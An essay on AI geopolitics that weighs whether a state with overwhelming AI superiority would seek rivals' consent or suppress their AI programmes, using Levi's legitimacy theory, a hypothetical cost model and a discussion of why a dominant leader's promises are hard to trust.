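A leader that wants to prevent hidden AI projects needs staff who report their employers, officials who let inspectors in, and police who act on tips, and this help is hard to compel. In *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) list similar kinds of help that a legitimate government can expect, such as volunteering for the army and helping to solve local problems. Suppose machine surveillance alone has a 3% chance of finding a hidden project each month, and reports from local people raise that to 7%. The reports would then raise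 the chance of finding the project within two years from 52% to 82%.

Levi's second case also explains why an agreement needs residual enforcement even among willing members. A government that would forgo superintelligence may refuse if it thinks its neighbour will cheat. Coercing the neighbour then helps secure the first government's consent, so consent and coercion complement each other more than they serve as alternatives.

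Money alone may not buy this kind of cooperation. Levi cites research on Iraq after the 2003 war, which found that providing reasonable services was not enough to make people trust the government. People are especially wary of gifts from a state they regard as foreign. A leader that paid other governments well but imposed rules they had not helped write might get little cooperation beyond what it could observe.

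The comparison with taxes is limited because rulers wanted willing taxpayers for revenue and soldiers, whereas a leader with automated factories and forces might need neither from other countries. *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, which draws on Levi's earlier work, explains that, under the theory, rulers provide fewer public goods and rely more on coercion when taxpayers have little to bargain with. So the theory that explains why rulers seek consent also predicts that an overwhelmingly strong leader will care less about it. Other states could still offer information and access, but these would lose value as surveillance improved.

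### A hypothetical bill

The following invented numbers illustrate what superiority changes and what it may leave unchanged. Suppose suppression costs the leader $100 billion in the first year, while verification and enforcement under a deal cost $20 billion. Both costs grow at 2% a year, the discount rate is 5%, and both approaches are equally likely to fail. The present value of the costs is $3.33 trillion for suppression and $0.67 trillion for verification and enforcement. Rivals' consent is therefore worth the difference to the leader, about $2.67 trillion, which would fund a flat payment of about $133 billion a year forever.

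If superiority cut both costs to a tenth, the value of acquiescence would fall to $267 billion, and the most the leader should pay would fall to about $13 billion a year. On these figures, superiority would greatly reduce the value of consent but not eliminate it.

The risk of failure can reverse this result. If failure would cost the leader $50 trillion, about a year and a half of current American output, then a difference of half a percentage point in the yearly chance of failure adds $250 billion a year to the expected cost of the riskier option, whether that is suppression or a deal.

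| Most the leader should pay each year | Equal risk | Deal safer by half a point | Suppression safer by half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before superiority | $133 billion | $383 billion | Nothing (−$117 billion) |
| After superiority cuts both bills tenfold | $13 billion | $263 billion | Nothing (−$237 billion) |

The leader should choose whichever option is safer, and a tenfold fall in costs does not change that choice. If the deal is safer, the leader should pay $263 billion a year for it even though suppression has become cheap. It should refuse even a free deal if suppression is safer, even if suppression is still expensive.

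Overwhelming superiority makes small differences in risk more important. Before superiority, suppression has to be safer than a free deal by about 0.27 percentage points a year to be the better choice. Afterwards, 0.027 points is enough. That is one extra failure under the deal in about 3,750 years, a difference too small for any analyst to measure.

A much stronger leader would also fail less often. If superiority cut the risk of failure tenfold under both suppression and a deal, the deal's advantage would shrink from half a percentage point to a twentieth, and the most the leader should pay for it would fall from $263 billion to about $38 billion. But a leader whose economy had grown tenfold might also have ten times as much to lose, which would bring the figure back to $263 billion. Cheap drones and cameras are therefore not enough to make consent unnecessary, because the leader's chance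 of failure also has to fall faster than its potential losses rise.

Even a leader with overwhelming superiority may be safer seeking consent from some states and suppressing AI programs in others. An agreement can give the leader inspectors, tips from the public and fewer rivals trying to cheat, and it makes retaliation less likely. But it may also leave rivals with data centres and trained staff that they could use in a breakout, as the proposed US-Chinese halt would. Suppression can destroy those, but it gives rivals a reason to hide what remains, and the bombing of Iran led to the loss of international inspections there. Consent is probably safer with a nuclear-armed state, because one act of retaliation could cause much of the loss in the example. Suppression may well be safer with a weak state that the leader can search at will.

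Overwhelming superiority would also reduce what a rival could demand for its consent. A state that expects suppression to succeed has less to gain by refusing, so it should accept less. The leader would be willing to offer less too, but a deal may still be possible on terms that both sides would once have considered absurdly low.

### The strong leader's promises

Levi quotes the political scientist Barry Weingast's observation that a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to seize it. A leader in AI would have the same problem. The more easily it could ignore an agreement, the less reason others would have to sign one.

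The hypothetical bill shows how this could spoil a deal. Suppose the leader agrees, before it becomes superior, to pay a rival $100 billion a year. It intends to keep paying, because the payments have a present value of $2 trillion and save it $2.67 trillion. Superiority then cuts the cost of suppression and of checks to a tenth. The payments now save the leader only $267 billion, so if suppression is as safe as paying, it does better to stop paying and suppress the rival.

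A rival that expects this to happen in five years will value the promise at about $433 billion, a little over a fifth of its face value. To get terms worth $2 trillion, it would have to demand about $462 billion a year while the leader was still paying, far more than the leader could justify. The two sides could then fail to agree even though both would gain from a lasting deal.

If a deal still lowers the risk of failure by half a percentage point after the leader becomes superior, it still saves more than $5 trillion in present value, so the leader has a strong reason to keep paying $100 billion a year. A rival should therefore trust the leader only to the extent that it expects its own cooperation to keep making the leader safer.

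A leader could try to make its promise more believable by delivering benefits early. Delivering them in instalments protects the leader against a rival that cheats, but a rival that fears abandonment will want as much as possible in advance, in a form the leader cannot easily take back. A dominant leader could seize chips or stop shipments of medicine, but it would find it much harder to take back knowledge, such as how to make a vaccine or defend a computer network. Some of that knowledge, however, might help the rival build AI.

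Forethought suggests that AI might help states make binding commitments. For example, two governments could jointly build and inspect a system that releases payments automatically and that neither can alter alone. This might work between equals, but a state able to dominate the world could presumably seize or replace the system.

Courts, elections and a free press can also deter a government from breaking its word, which is one reason to trust a democracy's promises more than a dictator's. But superintelligence could weaken these checks in the country that builds it. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that the few people in control of the system would gain the same kind of advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states, making a coup much more likely to succeed. Forethought observes that a small group that had seized power would be unusually able to block the trade that spreads technology.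 The government best able to suppress everyone else might therefore also be the least likely to keep its promises.

Allies have reason to worry too. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could reassure them, or that a single country could avoid the problem because its government can stop a smaller group from breaking away. That government's power would not reassure an ally, which would be outside the country and could be the next to fall behind.

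The most reliable guarantee may be to leave other states able to do the leader serious harm. If China kept nuclear forces that the United States could not disable, Washington would have a continuing reason to honour an agreement. But it would also have given up a decisive strategic advantage, which its strongest advocates want because they don't trust China with such power. Both governments would have to agree on this arrangement while China could still refuse, because Washington could withdraw any guarantee it granted after winning.
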